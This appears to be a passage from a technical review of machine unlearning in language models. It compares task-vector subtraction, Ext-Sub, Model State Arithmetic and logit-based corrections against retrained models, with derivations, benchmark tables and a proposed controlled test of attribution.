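$$\theta_{\text{corrected}} = \theta_T - \alpha\,(\theta_A - \theta_E)$$

If both helpers start from θ₀, the starting weights cancel and the bracket is the difference between their task vectors. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses the same difference with the sign reversed. It subtracts the weights of a model trained towards harmful answers from those of a model trained towards harmless ones.

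### When the target already knows the text

GPT-2 seldom wrote toxic text before fine-tuning, so the toxic copy had a lot to learn, but a target model that needs unlearning has already learned its forget set. In experiments with image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues found that subtracting a vector damaged a skill less when fine-tuning had improved that skill less. They conclude that the technique is harder to use on a model that already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly.

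The usual way of unlearning with task vectors has this problem because, like *Who's Harry Potter?*, it trains the target further on the forget set. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* reports that on MUSE News, subtracting the task vector raised the target's verbatim memorisation from 57.89 to 77.42, while the retrained model scored 20.16. Knowledge memorisation fell from 64.43 to 58.76, but utility fell further, from 55.52 to 47.94.

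The paper doesn't explain why subtracting the vector increased copying, which one would expect from adding it. It also doesn't list task vectors among the methods it ran, so the figure may come from earlier work with different settings. Subtraction doesn't always increase copying. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary task vectors on MUSE Books with the model OLMo-2-7B, and verbatim memorisation fell from 0.49 to 0.13, slightly below the retrained model's 0.17. But the privacy score was still −84.3, so an attacker could easily tell that the model had trained on the books. The score for retained knowledge was 0.48, compared with 0.67 for the retrained model.

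### Extraction-before-Subtraction

An anti-expert's weights, like its outputs, also reflect general abilities, so subtracting all of the weights can damage the target. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023; a different team from the one behind BLUR) introduces Extraction-before-Subtraction (Ext-Sub), which tries to separate out the general abilities before subtracting the rest. The expert, a LoRA adapter trained on ordinary instructions, is also the target, and the method corrects it using an anti-expert, a second adapter trained on bad answers.

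The method multiplies out each adapter to get its full matrix of weight changes, then processes the two matrices row by row. Let e be a row of the expert's matrix and a the corresponding row of the anti-expert's.

1. Divide each row by its length, which gives the unit vectors ê and â.
2. Add them. The sum ê + â points halfway between the two rows, and Hu and colleagues treat it as the direction of general capability.
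3. Project a onto that direction. The projection is the anti-expert's general part.
4. Subtract the projection from a. The remainder is meant to be the deficiency, such as untruthfulness.
5. Subtract α times the remainder from e.

Suppose the expert's row is (2, 0) and the anti-expert's is (0.6, 0.8). The unit vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their sum is (1.6, 0.8). The projection of the anti-expert's row onto this direction is (0.8, 0.4), which leaves a remainder of (−0.2, 0.4). Subtracting this remainder from the expert's row at strength 1 gives the corrected row (2.2, −0.4), whereas subtracting the whole anti-expert row would give (1.4, −0.8).

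The first number went up, from 2 to 2.2, although the method is supposed only to take something away. The paper doesn't simplify its equations, but a short derivation, which is not in the paper, shows why this happens. Writing |a| for the length of a, the projection in step 3 is

$$\frac{a\cdot(\hat e+\hat a)}{|\hat e+\hat a|^2}\,(\hat e+\hat a) = \frac{|a|\,(1+\hat e\cdot\hat a)}{2\,(1+\hat e\cdot\hat a)}\,(\hat e+\hat a) = \frac{|a|}{2}\,(\hat e+\hat a)$$

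The angle between the rows drops out of the coefficient. Since a = |a|â, the remainder is

$$|a|\,\hat a - \frac{|a|}{2}\,(\hat e+\hat a) = \frac{|a|}{2}\,(\hat a-\hat e)$$

The remainder therefore always equals half the anti-expert's length times the difference between the two unit vectors. (The exception is a pair of rows that point in exactly opposite directions, which add up to zero and leave nothing to project onto.) Substituting this into step 5 gives

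$$e_{\text{corrected}} = \left(1+\frac{\alpha\,|a|}{2\,|e|}\right)e \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{2}\,a$$

At strength 1, the method strengthens the expert and subtracts half of the anti-expert. In the example, it multiplies the expert's row by 1.25, so the result is (2.5, 0) − (0.3, 0.4) = (2.2, −0.4).

### Does the method isolate a capability?

The formula produces a "general" part even when two rows are perpendicular, meaning that neither has any component along the other. If the expert's row is (2, 0) and the anti-expert's is (0, 1), the method assigns (0.5, 0.5) to general capability, a vector 71 per cent as long as the anti-expert's row, and treats (−0.5, 0.5) as the deficiency. This case may be common, since Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks were usually close to perpendicular, although two adapters trained on the same instructions are probably more alike.

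The split is thus a fact about the angle between two rows and says nothing about what either row does. But the method can still protect shared skills. Suppose the first number in each row stands for grammar, the second for something only the expert learned and the third for something only the anti-expert learned:

| | Grammar | Expert only | Anti-expert only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 1 | 0 |
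| Anti-expert | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain subtraction, strength 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Ext-Sub, strength 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Ext-Sub, strength 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Plain subtraction removes the grammar and Ext-Sub keeps it. The two rows have the same length here, and in that case the corrected row is

$$e_{\text{corrected}} = e - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,(a-e)$$

This method applies the usual formula to weights, using the expert as its own target and halving the strength. Grammar survives because it cancels in the difference between the two models' weights, though only partially when the rows have unequal lengths.

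Ext-Sub therefore depends on the same conditions as any other comparison of an expert with an anti-expert. If both adapters have learned a falsehood equally well, it cancels out of the comparison along with the grammar, so it stays in the model. A useful skill that the anti-expert lacks counts as a negative part of the deficiency, so subtracting the deficiency amplifies that skill.

The simplified formula also shows that the corrected matrix can be stored exactly as a compact adapter, although Hu and colleagues warn that storing it accurately this way may be impossible. The correction only rescales the rows of one adapter and subtracts a multiple of another, so two adapters of rank 16 always combine into one of rank 32 or less.

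### Truthfulness, toxicity and general ability

Hu and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B with adapters of rank 16. For truthfulness, they trained the expert on Alpaca-GPT4, a standard set of instructions and answers, and the anti-expert on the same instructions with false answers written by ChatGPT. For toxicity, they trained the anti-expert on toxic comments, each paired with an instruction written by ChatGPT. The table shows the results as percentages. General ability is the average score on tests of knowledge, school mathematics and reasoning, which the researchers ran separately after each correction.

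| Adapter | True and informative answers | General ability, truthfulness correction | Toxic answers | General ability, toxicity correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31.2 | 25.1 | 12.5 | 25.1 |
| Plain subtraction, best strength | 31.8 | 25.2 | 10.0 | 24.5 |
| Ext-Sub, strength 1 | 33.5 | 24.6 | 9.0 | 24.1 |
| Ext-Sub, strength 2 | 34.4 | 24.8 | 6.0 | 22.6 |

The improvements are modest. The toxicity test had only 200 instructions, so the drop from 12.5 to 6.0 per cent means 12 toxic answers instead of 25. With a second instruction set, WizardLM, the best setting reduced toxic answers from 14.5 to 10.5 per cent but barely raised the share of true and informative answers, from 24.8 to 25.2 per cent.

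Hu and colleagues' method did not harm basic abilities when used to improve truthfulness, the only case in their main comparison of abilities. Their conclusion that the method does no such harm does not hold for toxicity. In the appendix, the toxicity results at strength 2 show the score on school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning falling from 11.5 to 6.5 per cent. One possible reason is that the toxic anti-expert and the expert were trained on different instructions, so the two adapters had fewer skills in common to cancel.

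Ext-Sub's main advantage over plain subtraction is stability. Plain subtraction made the model repeat itself at strengths above 0.6. When asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster, the model kept repeating one sentence about the tortoise's shell, and at strength 1 it generated an endless made-up conversation. With Ext-Sub, the model stayed fluent, and its answer changed from wrong to hedged but mostly right.

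The derivation suggests that the protection comes from the added expert rather than from more precise subtraction. At strength 0.6, plain subtraction leaves only 40 per cent of whatever the two adapters learned equally. Ext-Sub at strength 2 subtracts the whole anti-expert, as plain subtraction does at strength 1, but strengthens the expert enough to make up for the loss. Strengthening the expert by the same factor without subtracting anything would be a useful control, since that alone might produce some of the improvement. Hu and colleagues compare their method only with the unmodified expert and with plain subtraction.

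Order also matters when a developer removes two behaviours in turn, because the second removal uses angles measured from an expert that the first has already changed. With the Alpaca-GPT4 expert, 7.0 per cent of answers were toxic when the researchers removed untruthfulness first and 5.0 per cent when they removed toxicity first. Plain subtraction gives the same result in either order.

None of these experiments removes the influence of a set of training documents. The expert never trained on ChatGPT's false answers, so retraining it without them would give the same model, and the correct forget-set contribution would be zero. The results are evidence about steering a model's behaviour, as in DExperts, but do not show whether the method could undo the effect of training on a particular book or article.

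### Model State Arithmetic

Rezaei and colleagues keep plain subtraction but compute the vector from a different starting point. Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights at stages of its training, in case a run fails. Model State Arithmetic, or MSA, starts from a checkpoint θ_C that the developer saved before the model saw the forget set. Fine-tuning it on the forget set gives an anti-expert, and fine-tuning it on a retain sample of similar size gives an expert. The method then applies both changes to the finished target:

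$$\theta_{\text{corrected}} = \theta_T - \alpha_A\,(\theta_A-\theta_C) + \alpha_E\,(\theta_E-\theta_C)$$

When the two strengths are equal, the checkpoint cancels out, leaving the usual difference between the anti-expert and the expert. The retain sample is optional. The checkpoint can't replace the target because it lacks everything the target learned afterwards.

On TOFU's 10 per cent task, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was closest in meaning to the true answer, the retrained model's answer or one of several false answers. Human judgements matched GPT-4o's in 96 per cent of the 200 cases checked. The table shows how often answers about forgotten authors were not closest to the true answer, how often they were closest to the retrained model's answer, and how often the model still answered correctly about retained authors.

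| Llama-3.1-8B, TOFU 10% | Truth forgotten | Matches retrained | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| MSA, checkpoint just before TOFU | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| MSA, checkpoint before instruction training | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary task vector | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.99 |

The task vector in this comparison also had a retain vector and its own tuned strengths, so the main difference from MSA is the starting point. Starting from a clean checkpoint nearly doubled agreement on retained authors and raised the match with the retrained model from 0.27 to 0.46. RMU forgot more, but it often refused to answer, which the retrained model would not do.

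A match of 0.46 is better than it looks, because even two retrained models wouldn't match perfectly. A retrained model makes up its answers about authors it has never read about, and a second one would make up some different answers. The researchers didn't score a second retrained model, so the highest achievable match is unknown.

TOFU's own forget quality measure was less consistent, at 0.64 with the older checkpoint but only 0.04 with the newer one, just under the 0.05 threshold. Rezaei and colleagues moved this measure to an appendix because they found it too sensitive. They chose the strengths using a score that rewards matching the retrained model's answers on a sample of the questions. A developer without a retrained model couldn't compute that score.

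### Restoring what misinformation overwrote

The RESTOR benchmark requires a correction to restore lost knowledge. The researchers damaged what models knew by training them on false documents about well-known people and other entities, then tried to undo the damage. Accuracy on 1,051 questions was as follows.

| Target | Before the false documents | After | Ordinary task vector | MSA, latest clean checkpoint | MSA, earliest checkpoint tried |
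|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.8 | 44.3 | 44.5 | 64.0 | 59.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49.8 | 37.6 | 38.5 | 47.8 | 45.7 |

MSA with the latest clean checkpoint recovered about 96 per cent of the lost accuracy on Llama and 84 per cent on OLMo, while the task vector recovered almost none. However, the target had learned only the forget set since that checkpoint. Fine-tuning the checkpoint on the forget set therefore largely repeats the training that produced the target, so subtracting the change leads back to the checkpoint, which the test's design makes the correct result.

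The last column is better evidence. The earliest OLMo checkpoint had been trained on 500 billion tokens, about 3.5 trillion fewer than the model that was later trained on the false documents, and MSA still recovered two thirds of the loss. The vector from that checkpoint must therefore have had a similar meaning in the later model.

This worked less well on TOFU. With OLMo checkpoints up to about 300 billion tokens old, the match with the retrained model stayed between 0.42 and 0.45. With the 500-billion-token checkpoint it fell to 0.31, and the score for retained authors fell from 0.82 to 0.64. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that misinformation leaves an unusually distinctive mark on the weights, which an old checkpoint can still reproduce.

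An early checkpoint doesn't improve every method. The researchers also ran other unlearning methods on a clean checkpoint and transferred the resulting change to the target. For NPO on Llama-3.2-1B, this lowered the score for retained authors from 0.92 to, at best, 0.71. Evidently, the change from ordinary training on the forget set transfers better than the change from unlearning text the checkpoint had never learned.

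### What the checkpoint must not have seen

MSA assumes that the checkpoint comes before the model's first exposure to the forget set. To test this, Rezaei and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, then on about 20 million tokens of web text, then on TOFU again, and computed the vector from each stage.

| Starting point for the vector | Seen the forget set? | Matches retrained | Retained | Forget quality |
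|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | No | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Instruction-trained model | No | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| After the first round of TOFU | Yes | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| After the web text | Yes | 0.35 | 0.89 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Finished target | Yes | 0.30 | 0.81 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

Both clean starting points passed the forget-quality test, and all three exposed ones failed it badly. Training on web text between the two rounds of TOFU didn't make the exposed checkpoint clean again.

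For a famous novel, the last clean checkpoint may date from very early in pretraining, where the OLMo results are weakest. A developer also needs a record of when the model saw each document, which Rezaei and colleagues hope developers will start keeping. Outsiders can use the method only on the few model families with published checkpoints, such as OLMo and Pythia.

The problem can go unnoticed on MUSE Books. With the latest OLMo checkpoint, MSA scored 0.16 for verbatim memorisation and 0.65 for retained knowledge, close to the retrained model's 0.17 and 0.67. Its privacy score of 14.7 was much closer to zero than the ordinary task vector's −84.3. But Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data may overlap with the books. The retrained model started from the same pretrained weights, so it would also have learned from any overlapping text. The scores therefore show that MSA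 can undo the last round of training on the books, but not whether it removes what the model learned from them earlier.

### Weight differences and output differences

Subtracting weights and subtracting logits give the same result if logits change in proportion to weights. Let d be the weight difference θ_A − θ_E, and let J(θ) be the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each weight, for a model with weights θ. For small changes,

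$$z(\theta_T-\alpha d) \approx z(\theta_T) - \alpha\,J(\theta_T)\,d, \qquad z_A - z_E \approx J(\theta_0)\,d$$

The two corrections agree if J is the same at the target as at the helpers' starting point. Ilharco and colleagues expect this to be roughly true during fine-tuning. They compared averaging two image classifiers' weights with averaging their outputs, and the resulting accuracies had a correlation of 0.99. However, averaged weights lie between those of two working models, while subtraction produces weights outside that range, where the approximation may fail sooner.

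Subtracting weights and subtracting logits can give different results, even in a model with a single weight w and a logit of w². Suppose the expert has a weight of 1 and the anti-expert 1.5, so their logits are 1 and 2.25. If the target's weight is also 1.5, subtracting the weight difference of 0.5 gives a logit of 1, and so does subtracting the logit difference of 1.25. If the target's weight is 3, its logit is 9. Subtracting the logit difference gives 7.75, but subtracting the weight difference gives 2.5², or 6.25. The same change in weight has a larger effect in the second target, so a vector from an old checkpoint may have the wrong strength in a finished model.

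The two approaches also differ in practice:

| | Subtracting logits | Subtracting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Helper models | Can be much smaller than the target | Must match the target's architecture |
| Generating text | Runs three models | Runs one model |
| Control over single tokens | Can ignore rare tokens or block increases | None, since one change affects every prediction |
| What remains of the target | Its weights are unchanged | Its weights are changed |

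Fine-tuning full-size helper models takes more compute at the start, but the corrected model needs no extra compute per token, so separating the weights is better suited to a model with many users.

The error bound for logit corrections has no counterpart for weights, because how a weight difference affects a prediction depends on the rest of the network. A developer can also inspect a logit correction at any token.

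A developer can publish the corrected weights without publishing the target. But anyone who obtains the subtracted vector can add it back and recover the original model exactly, so the developer has to keep the vector as secure as the target.

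## Checking the attribution against a retrained model

Researchers make three kinds of claim about a corrected model, and each needs its own evidence:

- Hiding: the model no longer produces the forgotten content.
- Matching: the model gives every answer the same probability as the retrained model does.
- Attribution: the model difference is proportional to what the forget set contributed to each ability, and is near zero for abilities that came from elsewhere.

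Hiding is the easiest to demonstrate, but it doesn't establish that a model matches the retrained model. A model that refuses every question hides content that the retrained model would partly get right. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object in *Position* that several later studies ran TOFU without its retrained model and counted any failure to reproduce an answer as successful forgetting. A match doesn't guarantee hiding either, because the retrained model will repeat any fact that the retain set also contains.

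If a corrected model matched the retrained model on every token after every text, the attribution would have to be right too. The amount subtracted would then equal the forget-set contribution, apart from a shared constant. But benchmarks usually pool their scores over many questions, and errors can cancel in the pool. In this invented example, the numbers are probabilities of the right answer:

| Model | Ten facts from the forget set only | Ten facts from both sets | Average |
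|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Correction A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Correction B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Correction A is wrong on every question, but its average is exactly right. Correction B reverses what should be kept and what should be removed, yet it would still pass a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test perfectly, because that test compares two pools of values without pairing them by question.

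### Comparing distributions

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* contains one of the most direct tests of whether a logit correction matches the retrained model. Using Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 5 per cent task, the researchers estimated each model's distribution of log truth ratios and measured its KL divergence from the retrained model's.

| Method | Divergence from the retrained model | 95% interval |
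|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.268 | 0.164 to 0.610 |
| ULD | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.132 |
| EASE | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.078 |

EASE came closest, but its interval overlaps ULD's, so the test doesn't clearly separate the two. Both are clearly closer than SimNPO.

TOFU's forget quality ranks the methods differently, although it uses the same truth ratios. On this task SimNPO, the method with the largest divergence, had the best forget quality at 0.99, followed by EASE at 0.92 and ULD at 0.73. The paper doesn't discuss the conflict. It may arise because forget quality depends on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A few extreme values hardly affect that gap but can dominate a KL divergence.

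Both measures also depend on a fixed list of right and wrong answers. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B on the 1 per cent task. Forget quality, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is best, improved from −20.7 to −5.0. The model nevertheless still recited some original answers word for word, for instance that an invented author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When the researchers calculated forget quality from the original answers instead of the reworded ones, it fell to −31.1. (A score of −5.0 still fails the test, so the example shows that an improved score can mislead, not that a model with a passing score can recite the forget set.)

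Cho and colleagues propose a measure, FADE, that needs no reference answers. They sample 100 answers to each question from each model and calculate how likely each model finds the other's answers:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_R}\left[\log\frac{p_R(y \mid c)}{p_{\text{corrected}}(y \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{corrected}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{corrected}}(y \mid c)}{p_R(y \mid c)}\right]$$

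FADE is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Suppose the retrained model gives a forgotten answer a probability of 0.20, the target gives it 0.60 and an unlearned model gives it 0.001. If all other answers count as one alternative, FADE is about 0.72 for the target and 1.10 for the unlearned model. By this measure, unlearning has moved the model further from the retrained one, even though the model is now far less likely to give the forgotten answer.

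Cho and colleagues found this pattern on TOFU when they tested five methods that change the target's weights. Many of the resulting models were further from the retrained model than the target had been. None of the five methods uses an expert and an anti-expert, but researchers could calculate FADE for a logit correction, since the correction produces a probability for every token. They would also need the baseline that Cho and colleagues include, the distance that random variation in training produces by itself.

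### Privacy and repeated sampling

A model can answer questions much as the retrained model does and still fail a privacy test, as EASE did on MUSE News. Its privacy score of 31.1 (0 is ideal) suggests that it removed too much. Three training runs averaged 32.9 with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the score was not due to one unlucky run. ULD and SimNPO were further from the ideal, at 75.1 and 75.9.

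(The paper's appendix defines this score as 100 times a difference between two attack results, each between 0 and 1. Two other methods score above 100, which that definition doesn't allow, so the figures probably follow MUSE's original definition as a percentage change.)

The researchers also ran EASE at a lower strength for both assistants, which lets us check whether any one strength would match the retrained model.

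| MUSE News | Verbatim memorisation | Knowledge memorisation | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 20.2 | 31.7 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| EASE, strength 0.8 | 22.7 | 40.7 | 36.6 | 52.0 |
| EASE, strength 1.3 | 13.1 | 32.3 | 31.1 | 49.9 |

If the scores change steadily between these settings, verbatim memorisation reaches the retrained model's level at a strength of about 0.93. Knowledge memorisation would then be about 38, still well above the retrained model's score. A strength high enough to bring it down to that score suppresses the articles' wording too much. The difference between the assistants therefore seems to overstate what the forget set contributed to wording, relative to what it contributed to facts.

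Divergence Decoding produced a closer match on TOFU. Merchant and Levy got these results with a target of 8 billion weights and helpers of 1 billion weights. Higher privacy scores are better.

| Strength | Forgetting | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (target) | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 1.3 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 1.4 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
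| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 |

The two scores come from different tests, yet both approach the retrained model's values at nearly the same strength, which is good evidence of a match on average. The privacy score also penalises excess removal, so it falls at strengths above 1.5 while the forgetting score keeps rising.

In Merchant and Levy's TOFU results, the range of settings that match retraining appears narrow, although they write that a broad range gives results statistically indistinguishable from it. Of the 16 strengths they tried with these helpers, only 1.4 and 1.5 gave a privacy score within the margin of error of the retrained model's. With helpers of 3 billion weights, only 1.2 did. The rule that blocks the tokens with the largest differences reached a privacy score of at most 0.81.

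Merchant and Levy also tested whether the forgotten answers come back when a user asks repeatedly. Chat systems choose tokens partly at random, so a rare answer can still appear after many attempts. If a model gives a forgotten answer 5 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 attempts is 64 per cent. The retrained model is again the right comparison, because it will occasionally guess correctly. If it does so 2 per cent of the time, the chance over 20 attempts is 33 per cent. On Leak@K, a benchmark for this kind of leak, they describe their logit corrections as competitive. A single model trained to imitate the linear correction matched the retrained model.

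### Forgetting 2008 without ruling it out

Removing too much can be harmless if the aim is to keep a model from writing toxic text. It matters in Merchant and Levy's financial example, where a model that has forgotten 2008 should still give a crisis the same probability that people gave it at the time.

Suppose the target, with hindsight, gives a recession a probability of 0.70, while a model retrained only on earlier text gives it 0.20. The odds are 7 to 3 in the target and 1 to 4 in the retrained model, so the forget set multiplied the odds by 9.3. If the helpers' difference equals this contribution, a strength of 1 gives the correct 0.20, and a strength of 1.5 gives 0.076. The lower number would score better on a test of hiding, but a trading strategy based on it would take more risk than the information available at the time justified.

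In an experiment from their 2025 work, Merchant and Levy asked Gemma 3 to choose stocks and suspected that it judged Southwest and United by the airlines' older reputations. They trained the anti-expert on accounts of the two companies' performance from 2014 to 2016 and the expert on accounts from 2022 to 2024. The correction changed the model's choices in the intended direction. Without a retrained model for comparison, however, nobody could tell how often it should have chosen each airline, or whether the correction had removed the bias or replaced it with the opposite one.

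For past events, forecasts published at the time can partly substitute for the retrained model. If economists in 2007 put the risk of recession near 20 per cent and the corrected model's estimate is 7 per cent, the correction has probably removed too much. The comparison is only approximate, since a model trained on the same information might reasonably have produced a different estimate from the economists'.

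### Moving the correction into the weights

A logit correction leaves the target's weights unchanged, so Yoon and colleagues, like Ren and colleagues, don't count it as removal. But Yoon and colleagues' definition of approximate unlearning lets researchers measure the distance from the retrained model by behaviour, including the rule that turns predictions into text. A corrected system could meet that definition if it closely matched the retrained model and users saw only its outputs.

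For cases where running three models is impractical, Merchant and Levy train the target to imitate its own corrected predictions, a process called distillation. The three-model system acts as a fixed teacher, and a copy of the target is the student. On the forget set, training reduces

$$\text{loss} = T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{student}}}{T}\right)\,\middle\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{corrected}}}{T}\right)\right)$$

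The temperature T, which was 1.5 in their best TOFU run, flattens both distributions so that less likely tokens affect training more. After training, the developer can discard the helpers and run the student alone.

| TOFU | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Three models, strength 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
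| Distilled student | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The student did slightly worse than its teacher on privacy and utility, but its combined score was well above the 0.67 of the best competing methods. Good settings were harder to find on MUSE.

Distillation costs more at the start and less for each token generated. With N weights in the target, n in each helper, d_f tokens in the forget set and k passes over it, running three models becomes the more expensive choice after

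$$I = k\,d_f\left(\frac{3N}{2n} + 1\right)$$

tokens. For a target of 8 billion weights, helpers of 1 billion, ten passes and a forget set of 1 million tokens, that is 130 million tokens.

To find out which layers distillation affects, Merchant and Levy measured the gradient of the loss on each layer's weights before any training. The gradient reached the whole network and was largest in the middle layers, where earlier research had located stored facts. They conclude that distillation affects more than the final layers. However, the measurement only shows where training starts to act, not what remains after it finishes.

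Trying to recover the content is a better check. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a little extra fine-tuning, or storing the weights at lower precision, restored content that a model seemed to have forgotten. Merchant and Levy tested the student through its outputs, which doesn't rule out such recovery. Another check is to compare internal representations with those of a population of retrained models, as *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) did for image classifiers. It found that methods that passed the usual output tests often left representations unlike those of any normal retrained model, and that relearning attacks could then recover some of the lost information.

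Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that, even with perfect retraining, access to models from before and after exact unlearning can expose the removed data.

### Removing examples or the concept behind them

A model retrained without the forget set is the right standard only if the aim is to undo the effect of those particular examples. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call this aim untraining and use "unlearning" to mean removing the concept that the examples illustrate.

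They illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning a concept with a data set of simple shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star, and the remaining data include several more circles but few stars. A model retrained without the forget set still recognises the two circles, because it learned about circles from the others, but it gets the star wrong. Untraining should reproduce exactly this result. Unlearning circles and stars as concepts should instead produce a model like one retrained without any circles or stars, including those outside the forget set. The two aims coincide if the forget set contains every example of the concept.

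Untraining may require no change to the model. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model predicts an example correctly after training on it, minus the probability when trained without it. For one of many similar circles, these probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.94, giving a score of 0.01. When the score is this low and the example has little effect on other predictions, the original model is already close to the retrained one, although removing the concept of a circle would still require a large change.

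The distinction also affects which tests are suitable. A privacy attack tests whether particular examples were in the training data, so it checks for untraining. A model could pass it on the listed examples of weapon-making instructions and still be able to explain how to make the weapon, because it learned from other examples.

An expert trained on other circles can still recognise circles, so most of what it shares with the anti-expert cancels in the difference between the two models, which then estimates the effect of untraining. To remove the concept, a developer would have to train the expert on data with no circles. The formula would stay the same, but the expert's data and the retrained model used to check the result would both have to change. For a very general ability, such as detecting edges in images, it may be impossible to define which examples to leave out, and Triantafillou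 and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition.

Researchers have not settled on terminology. Yoon and colleagues make a related distinction but want to reserve "machine unlearning" for removing specified examples, the goal that Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining".

### A test with facts in known places

A researcher could test attribution directly by controlling where each fact occurs. The researcher would invent several hundred facts, so that no earlier training could have supplied them, and randomly assign each to one of five groups. After training the target, the helpers and several retrained models, the researcher would ask about every fact in new wording.

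| Where the fact occurs | Target | Retrained model | True contribution of the forget set | Likely cause of a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set only | Knows it | Guesses | Large | Too small: the expert is contaminated, or the helpers learned less than the target |
| Retain set only | Knows it | Knows it | About zero | Not zero: the anti-expert lacks retained knowledge |
| Both sets | Knows it | Knows it | Small | Too large: the expert's sample left the fact out |
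| Half in each set | Can combine the halves | Guesses | Large | Too small: the anti-expert lacks one half or can't combine them |
| Neither set | Guesses | Guesses | About zero | Not zero: the helpers differ in format or confidence |

DUSK already has the first three groups and a retrained model, but its tests don't include helper models. Merchant and Levy's takeover experiment is a small precedent for the assignment. They sorted 41 deals by date, assigned them alternately to two sets, and ran the experiment twice, switching the sets' roles for the second run. This swap guards against the possibility that one set was easier to forget.

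For each question, the researcher would calculate the log-odds L of the right answer against a fixed set of wrong ones, then compare the estimated contribution with the true one:

$$\text{error} = \alpha\,(L_A - L_E) - (L_T - L_R)$$

Suppose a fact occurs only in the forget set, and the right answer to a question about it has a probability of 0.90 in the target, 0.10 in the retrained model, 0.80 in the anti-expert and 0.20 in the expert. The true contribution is ln 81, or 4.39, and the helpers' difference is ln 16, or 2.77, so a strength of 1.58 makes the error zero. Now suppose a fact occurs in both the forget set and the retain set, but the expert's sample omits it. The target and the helpers give the same probabilities as before, but the retrained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.85. The true contribution is then only 0.46, so the same strength overestimates it by 3.93.

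The researcher should choose the strength on half of the facts and report each group's average absolute error on the other half, so that positive and negative errors don't cancel. The differences among the retrained models show how much error chance alone would produce. If one strength brings every group's error down to about that level, the model difference has measured the forget set's contribution to these facts.

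Testing attribution for broader abilities requires more than isolated facts. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics. After a correction, it might fail on those exact problems but still solve new ones with a method it learned from them. If the retrained model can't solve the new problems, that skill also came from the forget set. A sixth group could therefore cover an invented procedure that is taught only in the forget set and tested on problems that appear in neither set.

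The experiment requires several rounds of retraining, so using small models would keep the compute manageable. Adding the facts during fine-tuning would take the least compute, but scattering them through a small model's pretraining data would more closely resemble a real removal request.
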